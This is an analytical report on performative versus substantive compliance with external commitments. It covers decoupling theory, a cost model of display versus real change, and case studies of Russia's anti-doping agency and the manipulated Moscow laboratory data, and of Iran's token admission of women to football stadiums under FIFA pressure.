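# Performative and substantive compliance with externally imposed commitments

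## What performative compliance is and why it pays

Performative compliance means appearing to conform to a commitment without changing the conduct it addresses. For example, the owner of a building puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state, and the signs give that protection even if no one ever tells a smoker to stop. This example comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a founding text in the study of how organisations respond to outside pressure. Researchers have since described the same pattern in charities, multinational companies and banking supervision, and critics now accuse AI companies of it.

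A commitment here is an undertaking about conduct that an organisation accepts because someone else controls something it wants. The outside party that demands the undertaking is the imposing body, such as a sports federation, a government or a large buyer. The reward is whatever the organisation gains by appearing to comply, such as eligibility for a competition, accreditation, a contract, a good name or lighter regulation. Substantive compliance means changing conduct as the commitment demands, compared with what the organisation would otherwise have done. A company can fully keep a promise to go on doing what it already does, but the promise makes no difference to its conduct. Token compliance means offering a small, visible instance of the demanded conduct in place of the general change, such as one smoke-free room in a building where people smoke everywhere else.

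### Formal rules and daily work

Older theories of bureaucracy held that organisations build departments, job titles and written procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. But field research repeatedly found staff who broke the rules, managers who left decisions unimplemented, and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal structures spread anyway.

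Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation with the expected parts attracts money, staff and trust whether or not those parts improve its work. One of their examples is firms that commission econometric analyses. Nobody may read, understand or believe the analyses, but they reassure investors before a plan goes ahead, and if it fails, managers can cite them as evidence of prudence.

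Structures adopted to satisfy outsiders interfere with an organisation's work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict one another. Decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice, avoids the drawbacks of the alternatives. Resisting the rules would lose the organisation support, admitting that its structure does not match its work would lose it legitimacy, and promising reform would condemn its present arrangements. Under decoupling, managers delegate work to professionals and do not monitor it closely. They keep goals vague and measure what is safe to measure, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated and pays little attention to cure rates. Inspections continue only as a formality, because a serious one would document the inconsistencies.

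Meyer and Rowan's argument was theoretical, a set of propositions with suggestions for testing them. Decoupling should be easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a customer or a government can inspect each car and discredit a bad one, but cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. They also refused to call decoupling fraud. People who believe in the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether the arrangement does harm overall.

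Thirty-five years later, the demand for audits and transparency had grown, and organisations found it harder to sustain a plain gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that attention to this gap had hidden a more common and more consequential one between means and ends. Suppose a foundation funds only charities that have a strategic plan. One charity writes a plan and puts it in a drawer, which is decoupling in the sense above. Another follows its plan, holds the meetings and files the reports, but its clients are no better off. The second charity has a means-ends gap, because it carries out the policy but the policy does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this gap to grow more complicated, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their main work, because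 they monitor activities whose effects are unknown.

The charity example is close to real life. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations, randomly sampled from the San Francisco Bay Area, and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often required a plan as a condition of support. What directors called a strategic plan varied widely, as did how they used it. Some had become fervent believers in their plans, while others struggled or failed to put them into practice. Bromley and colleagues attributed unused plans to a lack of "will or capacity", so an organisation that doesn't use its plan may be unable to carry it out rather than cynical about it.

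It also matters whose goals a practice is judged against. Bromley and colleagues asked whether a practice served the organisation's own core goals. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, asked whether it served the goals of the people who wrote the rules. That is the more useful test for a commitment imposed from outside.

### A small model of the incentive

Wijen wrote about voluntary sustainability standards, the labels on timber, fish or coffee that inform buyers about conditions they cannot see in the product. Firms that adopt such a standard must pay for certification and for changes in production, and they may be tempted to take the benefits without bearing the costs. Some simple algebra shows when a firm would do this.

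Let R be the value of the reward. Real change costs C and display costs D, which is normally much smaller. An organisation that only displays compliance faces exposure with probability p, and exposure costs it L. If the imposing body grants the reward on display, the two courses are worth:

- real change: R − C
- display: R − D − pL

Display is a better choice than real change when C − D > pL, that is, when the saving from not changing exceeds the expected loss from exposure. For illustration, suppose C = 100, D = 10 and L = 300, so the saving is 90. At p = 0.2 the expected loss is 60, so display is better, but at p = 0.4 it is 120, so real change is better. The two options are equal at p = 0.3.

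R does not affect that comparison, but it matters once the organisation can also refuse, for a payoff of zero. With R = 150, real change is worth 50, so an organisation that fears exposure will reform. With R = 80, real change loses 20 and is never worth making. Display still returns 10 at p = 0.2 but loses 50 at p = 0.4, so the organisation then refuses. Stricter checking turns display into reform only if the reward covers the cost of the reform. Otherwise it leads to refusal, which may be more honest but does not achieve what the imposing body wanted.

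The size of C can explain a good deal by itself. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand came under intense pressure to adopt international standards of banking supervision, corporate governance and disclosure. Walter's *Governing finance* found that the depth of the crisis and older features of the economies, such as family ownership of firms, made substantive compliance very costly for companies and politically difficult for governments. The result was cosmetic or "mock" compliance in varying degrees. As for D, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on "ethics washing", the promotion of an ethical image for the sake of reputation, and noted that it tends to go with activities that take few resources and carry little risk. For example, companies adopt internal audits, which are hard to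 carry out, less often than ethical principles, which are easy to write.

L depends on when the display is exposed. Suppose the loss of 300 consists of the reward, worth 150, and another 150 in fines and damaged reputation. An organisation stands to lose the full 300 if the check comes before the reward, or if the imposing body can take the reward back. Once the tournament is over or the organisation has spent the money, it stands to lose only the other 150. Real change then becomes more profitable than display above p = 0.6 instead of p = 0.3, so a risk of p = 0.4 no longer deters display. Delay weakens the deterrent further, because the managers who chose display may have left by the time anyone finds out.

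The value of p also depends on whether the imposing body acts on what inspectors find, and it may have reasons not to. A federation that suspends an important member loses matches and fees, and a ministry that withdraws a certificate admits that it should not have issued one. If inspectors detect a display eight times in ten and the body acts on half of what they find, p is 0.4. If it acts on a quarter, p is 0.2, which is enough to make display worthwhile in the example above, even though the quality of inspection hasn't changed.

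Meyer and Rowan saw this reluctance in accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments, which accepted credentials and vague goals at face value because this made relationships more stable and certain than inspection did. They noted that the United States government had usually evaluated the social programmes it only partly controlled, but not those it controlled entirely. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, go further and point out that most work on decoupling assumes policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If the body imposing a commitment mainly wants to have obtained a promise, both sides gain from the display of compliance, and exposure depends on outsiders such as journalists, courts or former employees.

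The model assumes that an organisation calculates as a single actor and knows p. It also ignores conviction, though Wijen counts moral motives, alongside material interest and the wish for recognition, among the reasons firms adopt standards. The model may also suggest that an imposing body need only raise p and L, but Wijen's main argument is that doing so has a drawback. Where practices are hard to observe and their effects hard to trace, rule-makers who want real adoption turn to concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives, and uniform rules fit varied local conditions poorly. Firms then follow the rules without achieving their purpose, so closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. Wijen's argument is conceptual, but it would help explain why studies of sustainability standards disagree, with some reporting benefits and others finding modest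 effects, no effects or worse results among adopters.

### Refusal, failure, incapacity and ambiguity

An organisation can fall short of a commitment without pretending to comply. The simplest case is open refusal, in which the organisation declines the commitment or says that it will not honour it, and forgoes the reward or takes the penalty. According to *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, states have very seldom openly violated disarmament treaties to which they belong. When North Korea refused access to nuclear inspectors, in breach of its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it offered excuses and claimed to be in full compliance. Refusing inspectors can therefore be part of a display of compliance rather than an open refusal of the commitment.

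Honest failure is another distinct case, in which the organisation changes what it does but does not get the intended result, because the policy was wrong or circumstances changed. The means-ends gap counts as honest failure as long as the organisation does not claim results it knows it has not achieved.

Incapacity is harder to classify, because conduct stays the same, as it does in performative compliance. A small charity may have nobody who knows how to carry out a plan, and a ministry may have too few inspectors to enforce a law against some abuse. Such an organisation is displaying conformity if it certifies compliance anyway, however sympathetic its reasons, but not if it reports the shortfall and asks for time or money.

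When a commitment is worded ambiguously, the parties may disagree about what conduct it demands. If a company promises to "consult outside experts", one telephone call arguably satisfies the words. Anyone who calls that performative has to defend a particular reading of the promise, preferably one that both sides accepted when the company made it. Ambiguity can also suit either side. The organisations Meyer and Rowan described used vague goals, among other devices, to protect themselves from evaluation, and an imposing body that needs a signature quickly may welcome vague goals too.

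Scholars of international law have argued for decades about how often noncompliance has an innocent explanation. One school holds that states usually break treaty obligations because the text is unclear or their administrations are weak, and only occasionally by calculation. Its critics reply that good compliance records come largely from treaties that ask states to do little they would not have done anyway. The critics' point applies well beyond treaties, which is why this report defines substantive compliance by comparison with what the organisation would otherwise have done.

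None of these distinctions requires establishing motive. The definition of performative compliance depends on what an organisation shows and what it does, because outsiders can seldom observe intent and an organisation may not have a single intent. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Smith and colleagues describe something similar in AI companies, where a principle can lapse because each team believes another is responsible for it. Few outside observers will ever have as much access as the interviewers did. Conduct is not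 easy to establish either, but records, statistical comparisons and independent audits can establish it, and a charge of performative compliance based on them does not require proof of intent.

For AI companies, the formal policy at issue is usually a safety framework, a published document that states which risks the company tests its models for, which thresholds matter, and what it will do when a model reaches one. A threshold is a level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give an amateur serious help in making a biological weapon. If staff test a model and judge that it has reached a threshold, the company must apply the stated safeguards before releasing the model or developing it further, or else halt. Anyone can read the framework, but the tests and judgements take place largely inside the company. To know whether the company follows its framework, an outsider therefore needs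 verification, meaning a check of the company's conduct against evidence it does not control. A third-party compliance review, in which an outside party assesses whether the company follows its own policy, can provide this only if the reviewer sees more than the company chooses to show.

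## Russia's anti-doping agency and the Moscow laboratory data

In September 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in return for a promise of evidence, and then had to establish whether the evidence it received was genuine. WADA is a private foundation that maintains the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules on banned drugs and testing. Sports federations, organisers of major games and national anti-doping agencies sign the Code, and RUSADA accepted it in 2008. Governments do not sign it, so WADA can press the Russian state only through the bodies that do. Reinstatement made RUSADA a compliant signatory again, which matters because a country whose agency loses that status can lose the right to host championships or to compete under its own flag.

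### The doping scheme and the conditions for return

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award in *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) is the fullest record of the dispute. Its account begins with a December 2014 German television documentary about systematic doping in Russian athletics. A commission appointed by WADA confirmed widespread cheating, and on 18 November 2015 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant and suspended the accreditation of the Moscow Anti-Doping Laboratory. In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, alleged in the American media that the state had run the doping programme. WADA asked Professor Richard McLaren to investigate, and he upheld the allegation in two reports later that year.

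According to McLaren, the Ministry of Sport directed a scheme to hide doping, with help from the Federal Security Service. In his account, when a first screening in Moscow suggested a banned drug, RUSADA identified the athlete and a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the sample. If he chose to save it, the laboratory reported it to WADA as negative and falsified its own database to match. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the laboratory wall and swapped the athletes' urine for clean urine.

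In January 2017 WADA drew up a roadmap of criteria that RUSADA had to meet to regain its status. By May 2018 two were still unmet. Russia had to publicly accept McLaren's finding that an institutionalised doping scheme had existed, and its government had to give access to the urine samples stored in the Moscow laboratory and to the electronic data for every analysis from 2011 to 2015.

WADA had added the demand for data because of an extract from the laboratory's database that a whistleblower gave it in October 2017. The extract covered January 2012 to August 2015 and contained suspicious initial results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up with a confirmation test. Such results can have innocent explanations, so WADA needed the underlying instrument data and the samples to tell which athletes had doped.

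Russian officials answered in November 2017 that they could not hand over the samples. The Investigative Committee, a police agency answerable to the Russian president, had sealed them as evidence in a criminal case. The officials' letters did not mention the electronic data. That month, WADA's Compliance Review Committee, an independent panel that advises on such cases, unanimously recommended that RUSADA stay suspended. It did so again in May 2018, having seen no progress on either condition.

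### How the conditions softened

On 22 June 2018 WADA wrote to the Russian sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, that it would now accept a promise of access as meeting the access condition. The Investigative Committee had to agree unconditionally to provide the data, and access to the relevant samples, at an agreed time that year.

Kolobkov did not quite make that promise in his reply of 13 September. He offered the data "after the re-instatement of RUSADA and the consent of the Russian Investigative Committee". An independent expert acceptable to both sides would then copy it under the committee's supervision. WADA would therefore have to reinstate RUSADA before getting the data, and the committee, which had blocked access, would also have to consent.

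Instead of accepting the McLaren reports, as the other condition originally required, Kolobkov wrote that Russia fully accepted the International Olympic Committee's (IOC) December 2017 decision on the findings of its own inquiry, the Schmid report. The IOC had suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it 15 million dollars and barred sports ministry officials from the 2018 Winter Games. The Russian committee had never appealed, so Kolobkov was accepting a ruling that Russia had already let stand. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later read his letter generously, as confirmation that the Russian government no longer disputed the scheme, including the swaps at Sochi. At the time, the Associated Press (2018) reported that Russia still had not admitted state involvement, and RNZ described the new wording as a "lesser version" of the original condition.

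The Compliance Review Committee now changed its recommendation, saying that Russia had "sufficiently acknowledged" its failures, as quoted by RFE/RL. On 20 September WADA's executive committee voted in the Seychelles to reinstate RUSADA. Nine members voted in favour, WADA's vice-president and the member for Oceania voted against, and the European member abstained, according to WADA's press release (2018).

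The executive committee's decision required RUSADA and the sports ministry to "procure" the authentic data for WADA by 31 December 2018 and, by 30 June 2019, the re-analysis of any samples WADA wanted. Five days after the vote, WADA told both bodies that these were "critical" requirements, a term from a compliance standard in force since April 2018. Breaching a critical requirement could bring heavy consequences.

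### Checking the data

WADA's technical team went to Moscow on 17 December 2018 but could not agree terms of access with the Russian side, and the December deadline passed without the data. On 1 January 2019 WADA asked for an explanation by the 11th. Its experts entered the laboratory on the 10th and spent a week copying more than 23 terabytes of data, including the database. In April Russia also sent 2,262 stored samples. WADA did not open formal proceedings over the delay, but it did open them in September 2019, when it had evidence that the data had been altered.

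WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne had spent months looking for signs of tampering. The Court of Arbitration accepted the following sequence:

- On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's team travelled to Moscow, someone set the system clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups of the database and overwrote the free space on the disk, so that nobody could recover earlier deletions.
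- Between 1 and 9 January 2019, 19,982 files and folders disappeared.
- On 8 January someone set the clock to May 2015 and replaced the database with an older version, so that it appeared to have been there since then. In trying to restore the true date, the operator confused day and month and set the clock to 1 August 2019.
- On 16 January, during WADA's visit, someone formatted one disk on a second server and overwrote the free space on another.

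RUSADA did not dispute that the laboratory's system administrator had done these things, but called them maintenance. The administrator said in a written statement that he had been dealing with malfunctions. He did not appear for cross-examination, and RUSADA told the panel on the eve of the hearing that he had pneumonia. Russian experts had said the backups were deleted to free disk space, but about 93 per cent of the disk was already free. A report that RUSADA itself filed found no sign of instability in the database servers during those weeks.

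The whistleblower's copy was most useful in a dispute over messages between laboratory staff. In August 2019 Russian experts pointed WADA to messages in the Moscow database in which Rodchenkov and a colleague, Timofey Sobolevsky, seemed to discuss faking positive tests to extort money from athletes. If genuine, the messages would have made a state scheme look like private extortion. WADA's experts compared the database with the whistleblower's copy from 2017 and found that three messages differed, ten appeared only in the Moscow version, and 25 appeared only in the earlier copy. One of the altered messages was originally from a colleague telling Sobolevsky that something would soon be ready, but in the Moscow version it was from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov and referred to "our scheme involving the samples".

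RUSADA objected that WADA could not show the whistleblower's copy to be authentic and had withheld parts of it. In response, WADA's experts pointed to deleted files they had recovered from the Moscow disks. The recovered records of the three altered messages matched the whistleblower's copy and contradicted the database that Russia had handed over. When WADA's counsel asked RUSADA's forensic expert how this could have happened unless the earlier copy was genuine, he had no explanation.

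The panel found manipulation without relying on the whistleblower's copy, which it used only later to confirm the 10 inserted and 25 deleted messages. The copy's value as evidence depended on its agreement with traces that the Russian side had failed to destroy. Investigators also used the copy as a guide, and without it they might have had little reason to doubt the messages.

The changes also affected test results. By comparing two recovered backups, from 6 and 9 January 2019, the experts found altered records for three athletes. In one record, someone had lowered a 2013 testosterone reading to a level that would not raise suspicion. In October 2019 the sports ministry produced another hard drive to support its account, and WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered it too, only days before delivery.

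RUSADA's lawyers denied to the end that the data had been manipulated, but in September 2019 its director general had written that "we were betrayed" by those responsible for leading Russian sport out of the doping crisis. WADA never alleged that RUSADA had altered the data. The panel attributed the alterations to the "Russian authorities" because the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory when they were made.

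### The sanction and its halving

On 9 December 2019 WADA's executive committee unanimously declared RUSADA non-compliant and proposed four years of consequences. RUSADA contested the decision, which under the rules sent the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The sanctions took effect only with the court's award of 17 December 2020. The panel upheld the finding of non-compliance in full but reduced the consequences.

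| | WADA's request | The court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four years | Two years |
| Events | Olympic, Paralympic and Youth Olympic Games, world championships, other major multi-sport events | Olympic and Paralympic Games and world championships |
| Athletes | Neutrals who could show that the non-compliance did not implicate them | Neutrals not under suspension or exclusion for other reasons |
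| Uniforms | No Russian flag, colours or name | No flag, but colours allowed, and "Russia" if "neutral athlete" was equally prominent |
| Government officials | Barred from the events and from the boards of sports bodies | Barred, with a shorter list of officials and some exceptions |
| Leaders of Russia's Olympic and Paralympic committees | Barred from the events | Free to attend |

The panel had no doubt that the conduct was grave, calling it "breathtaking in its audacity", and it agreed that the rules permitted four years of sanctions. It chose two because the standard consequences for breaching a critical requirement were shorter, because WADA had meant to cover only one summer and one winter Games, and because the sanctions as a whole had to be proportionate. Two years still covered one of each, since the pandemic had delayed the Tokyo Olympics to 2021. The panel also worried about punishing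 a new generation of athletes. It rejected the demand that athletes prove themselves untainted, which might have required them to search 23 terabytes of data for their own names.

In a legal note on the award, WADA (2021) complained that the panel had not fully explained the reductions. It particularly regretted the ruling on athletes, because the panel itself had concluded that the manipulation would probably prevent or hinder the identification of those who had doped. The objection has some force, since deleting the records made it harder to prove cases against individuals. Athletes without a proven case could compete after the award, so the deletion partly worked even though investigators exposed it.

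In its comments on WADA's note, RUSADA (2021) called the findings one-sided and insufficiently proven, and protested that it was suffering for data it had never had access to. The panel had already considered the argument about access and held that RUSADA was strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, because otherwise any government could wreck its country's anti-doping work and leave the national agency to plead innocence. Although RUSADA could not control the data, neither it nor the ministry had objected to the condition in 2018 or warned WADA that they could not meet it, and RUSADA had kept the status it held on that condition.

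### Whether the reward came too early

Critics objected on the day of the vote, before anyone knew about the alterations. RNZ pointed out that WADA had kept RUSADA suspended for refusing access to the laboratory, then reinstated it while access was still refused. The Associated Press reported fierce criticism from athletes and anti-doping officials, including some inside WADA. The Canadian Olympic Committee's *COC statement on WADA’s decision to reinstate RUSADA* (2018) asked WADA to define its "strict conditions" and to publish timelines and means of enforcement.

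DW's *WADA reinstates Russia's anti-doping agency* (2018) reports that WADA defended the decision at the time by saying it set a clear timeline for access and that RUSADA would lose its status again if Russia missed it. The results are a stronger defence. WADA had withheld the status for almost three years and received nothing from the laboratory except what a whistleblower leaked. Within four months of the vote it had the database, and three months later it had the samples. The vote also gave WADA legal leverage over Russia. According to WADA's 2021 note, the compliance standard of April 2018 did not apply retroactively, so WADA could use it to punish the breach of a condition set in September 2018 but not the original doping scheme.

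That chronology is good evidence that reinstatement brought access, though Russia might also have yielded to a longer suspension. Reinstatement did not bring authentic data. If WADA had insisted on getting the data first, the Investigative Committee could still have altered it, but RUSADA would have remained suspended while experts examined it. Instead, RUSADA had its status back throughout the forensic investigation, and nearly 27 months passed between the vote and the first sanction. WADA also weakened its threat by imposing no penalty for the missed December deadline, though it might have lost the data by enforcing it.

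It is harder to say how much the data helped to catch dopers. The manipulations affected thousands of samples, and by the time of the award WADA had selected 298 cases for further investigation, but these were leads, not proven offences. The panel thought that nobody would ever know how many athletes and officials had escaped. It ordered RUSADA to investigate the affected cases and do everything possible to find the missing data. RUSADA replied that it had no jurisdiction over the data, Inside the Games reported. Individual cases moved slowly. *CAS 2020/A/6834 Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024), a Court of Arbitration for Sport case in which both copies of the database formed part of the background, reached an award about four years after the appeal.

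### The dispute over Russian law and RUSADA's status in 2026

The court's sanctions expired in December 2022, but RUSADA did not regain its status. An audit in September 2022 had produced one critical finding, that Russia's federal law on sport did not conform to the Code. According to Sportmail's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда ждет визита экспертов WADA в Россию*, WADA's executive committee withheld full status for that reason in 2023, and RUSADA took the matter to the Court of Arbitration. The parties paused the case in autumn 2025, and WADA revived it in March 2026. Russia's parliament passed amendments to the law in June, and President Putin signed them on 24 June.

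WADA's president, Witold Bańka, confirmed at a foundation board meeting in the second half of 2026 that the amendments in Russia's new law conformed to the Code. But he said that WADA must audit RUSADA before reinstating it, to make sure that it worked without political or other interference. The newspaper Sport-Express, in *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России*, quoted him as saying that his trust in the agency remained "very low". RUSADA's director general, Veronika Loginova, maintains that the agency has corrected everything the previous audit criticised, according to the Псковское агентство информации's *WADA пока не готово приехать в Россию для проверки РУСАДА* (2026).

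RUSADA therefore remained non-compliant in late 2026. Mehr News' *آژانس مبارزه با دوپینگ روسیه همچنین در فهرست سیاه وادا است* lists consequences including outside supervision of all RUSADA's sample collection and a ban on the Russian flag at the Olympics, the Paralympics and other multi-sport events until WADA restores RUSADA's status. The flag ban does not by itself keep Russian athletes out. Their entry also depends on the IOC and each sport's federation, and some federations excluded Russians after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine for reasons unrelated to doping.

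In 2018 WADA restored RUSADA's status before checking the evidence, but now it wants to inspect first. Bańka considers Moscow unsafe for auditors because of the war and drone attacks on the city, despite Russian assurances, and WADA has set no date for a visit. RUSADA cannot regain its status until WADA's auditors visit, even if Loginova is right.

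## Iran's football federation and women in stadiums

Like RUSADA, Iran's football federation had to answer to an international body for something its own government controlled. Soon after the 1979 revolution, the Iranian authorities began keeping women out of men's football matches, though no law required it. Human Rights Watch's *A Win for Iranian Women Football Fans* (2023) describes how officials enforced the ban with arrests and beatings, claiming that stadiums lacked the facilities to separate men and women.

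FIFA's statutes forbid gender discrimination, which is punishable by suspension or expulsion. FIFA's Human Rights Advisory Board found that Iran's ban on women in stadiums broke this rule and urged FIFA to set a deadline, according to The Swaddle's *FIFA, Iran ‘Assure’ Women Entry into Iranian Stadiums* (2019). Because a suspended federation cannot enter the World Cup, FIFA had leverage over Iran through its entry to the tournament. Outside leverage over Qatar's labour laws came from Qatar's role as host.

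### The demand of 2019

In March 2018 FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, attended the derby between Tehran's two biggest clubs, Persepolis and Esteghlal. Women had expected his presence to get them in, but the authorities arrested 35 women and girls who tried to enter (Human Rights Watch, 2018). In November he returned for the final of the Asian Champions League, and this time Iranian women were in the stands. In a statement published by FIFA, he called the day "a real breakthrough", put their number at over 1,000 and thanked President Rouhani for keeping his word. *Iranian women to attend football match freely for first time in decades* (Arab News, 2019) puts the number at about 850 and describes them as a select group. Women could not freely buy tickets, and Human Rights Watch noted that Iran had admitted hand-picked women before, at international volleyball tournaments.

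In June 2019 security forces locked women out of a friendly against Syria and detained some of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran has assured women can enter football stadiums* (2019). Maryam Shojaei, a campaigner whose brother captained the national team, says in Sport.pl's *Iran na krawędzi historycznej decyzji* (2026) that she was arrested for taking photographs outside the stadium and that her sister was beaten. She sent pictures of the bruises to Moya Dodd, a former member of FIFA's council, who showed them to Infantino. Days later he wrote to Iran.

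In a letter that month, FIFA told the federation to provide a timeline for admitting women to World Cup qualifiers or face consequences, TheStadiumBusiness (2019) reported. On 25 August a sports ministry official announced that women could attend the qualifier against Cambodia on 10 October.

Before that match, the death of Sahar Khodayari, an Esteghlal supporter, brought the ban worldwide attention. She faced charges for trying to enter Tehran's Azadi Stadium dressed as a man. In early September she set herself on fire outside a court, reportedly after learning she would go to prison for six months, and she died on 9 September.

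Ten days later, a FIFA delegation met the deputy sports minister and the federation in Tehran. FIFA (2019) then published its position that women had to be able to enter "all football matches" freely, in numbers determined by demand for tickets. But the statement set a date only for the Cambodia match and named no penalty. League matches were to follow under a protocol that FIFA and the federation would write together. The delegation also inspected the Azadi Stadium and found no noteworthy operational obstacles, which undercut officials' usual excuse.

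### How many seats and how many matches

Amnesty International's *Iran* (2019) reports that the authorities set aside four sections for women at the Cambodia match, with about 3,500 seats in a stadium that held about 78,000. Amnesty called the allocation a "cynical publicity stunt". Human Rights Watch's *Iran stadium seating cap endangers women* (2019) reports that women's tickets sold out in minutes. Six days before the match, the state news agency IRNA found that women had bought as many tickets as men, according to World Soccer Talk's *Iran says 3,500 female football fans 'guaranteed' at Cambodia match* (2019). The number of women's tickets was therefore set by officials rather than by demand.

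Women next attended a major match at the Azadi in January 2022, though for part of the time in between, the pandemic had kept men out too. More than 2,000 women saw Iran beat Iraq and qualify for the World Cup, according to Fox Sports' *Reports* (2022). On 29 March, Iran played Lebanon in the northeastern city of Mashhad. World Soccer Talk's *Iran again bans women from football stadium* (2022) cites Iranian media reports that the organisers had sold 12,500 tickets, 2,000 of them to women, but that the women could not get in. The federation acknowledged only nine ticket sales to women. In videos cited by Human Rights Watch (2022), women outside the stadium alleged that the authorities had used pepper spray on them.

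That summer FIFA and the Asian confederation wrote to the federation about domestic matches, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Iran May Finally Allow Women to Attend Football Matches in Person* (2022). The sports ministry then announced about 28,000 tickets for women at Esteghlal's league match against Mes Kerman on 25 August. DW's *Iran allows 500 women to attend men's football league match* (2022) reported that only 500 selected women got in. The NCRI Women's Committee (2022), part of an exiled opposition movement, said the online sale to women had lasted 15 minutes.

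In April 2023 police turned women away from the Tehran derby, according to Inside World Football's *Same old Iran. Women refused entry to 100th Tehran derby* (2023). In December the authorities admitted 3,000 women to the next derby. Infantino called this progress, while Shojaei, in DW's *Iran* (2023), thought it fell far short of a victory.

| Men's match at the Azadi Stadium | Women | Share of 78,000 seats |
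|---|---|---|
| Asian Champions League final, November 2018 | about 850 (FIFA: over 1,000) | 1.1% (1.3%) |
| Iran v Cambodia, October 2019 | about 3,500 | 4.5% |
| Iran v Iraq, January 2022 | over 2,000 | 2.6% |
| Esteghlal v Mes Kerman, August 2022 | 500 | 0.6% |
| Persepolis v Esteghlal, December 2023 | 3,000 | 3.8% |

Estimates of the stadium's capacity run as high as 100,000, which would reduce each share by about a fifth. The share was highest at the match for which FIFA had set a deadline.

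A much larger crowd of women, about 45,000, watched Sepahan play Persepolis in Isfahan in December 2024. But the federation's disciplinary committee had barred men from the match. The ban was a punishment because male fans had insulted a small group of women at an earlier match, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian press review*.

The share of matches open to women is harder to establish, but a rough upper limit can be calculated for one season. In July 2023 the federation's president, Mehdi Taj, promised that women would attend matches in the coming season of the 16-team league, according to *Iran lifts ban on women attending top league matches* (2023). Daryo's *Iranian women attend domestic football match after 40 year ban* (2023) reported that he named four provincial stadiums, with the Azadi in Tehran to follow. Early in the season the federation limited women to five stadiums, in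 Tabriz, Isfahan, Ahvaz, Tehran and Sirjan, according to Peace Mark. Each team hosts 15 matches, for a total of 240. If the Azadi served two clubs and each of the other stadiums served one, women could have attended at most 90 matches, or 37.5 per cent.

The true figure was probably well below that, since local authorities also withdrew access. Iran International reported in May 2024 that officials had barred women from the Nassaji club's matches against Persepolis and Esteghlal after a woman embraced Esteghlal's goalkeeper at a match in Arak. The ban extended restrictions already in force in Arak and Tabriz.

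By 2025 there was no official general ban, and *The Entry of Iranian Women into Stadiums*, by the lawyers Crespo Perez and Ahmadpanah (2025), said that women could attend international and league matches. But access still depended on the place and the occasion. In February 2025 the judiciary announced the arrest of two women at an Azadi league match for alleged "immoral behavior" (Iran International, *Iran arrests two female fans at football match*, 2025). In August 2026 women in the southern city of Abadan, which had first admitted them the year before, watched their team's opening league match, Gooya News (2026) reported. In November 2026 women elsewhere still faced ticket quotas and separate stands, and some stadiums did not admit them at all, according to an investigation by The Athletic relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

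### How a few open matches passed for compliance

The early openings to women coincided with FIFA's attention. Infantino was in the stadium in November 2018. A FIFA delegation was due at the Cambodia match to observe how far Iran complied, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iranian Women Attend Football Match in Major Challenge to Stadium Ban* (2019). The first league match opened to women within weeks of FIFA's letter. Between these occasions, women were locked out at the Syria friendly and in Mashhad.

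This token compliance works because the side under scrutiny chooses which matches inspectors see. Suppose a league plays 240 matches, opens four of them to women and invites inspectors to two of those four. The inspectors see women in the stands both times. If they had picked two matches at random, the chance that both were open to women would have been 4/240 × 3/239, or about 1 in 4,800. Even if the inspectors report honestly on the two matches they attended, their readers learn almost nothing about the other 238.

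The authorities could also offer much the same token concession more than once. Women had started from almost complete exclusion, so any opening looked like progress, as did any reopening after a closure. In 2018 Infantino said Iranian women were attending an official match for the first time in 40 years. FIFA (2024) later described the Cambodia match in almost the same terms, as the first men's international they had attended in 40 years. In November 2025 Infantino welcomed the admission of some women to a cup match in Mashhad as an "encouraging development", according to Dawn's *FIFA chief welcomes presence of female fans at Iranian cup match* (2025). Women with tickets had been shut out of the same stadium in 2022.

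FIFA's 2024 account of women's growing attendance omits the Mashhad lock-out. It also dates the first league matches with women outside Tehran to the 2024–25 season and includes Arak among them, although the goalkeeper incident happened there the season before. This suggests that FIFA was not recording each match carefully. FIFA also had its own reasons to see progress. Human Rights Watch thought Infantino might have overstated the change in November 2018 because his visit that March had gone so badly.

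### Whether the federation could have complied

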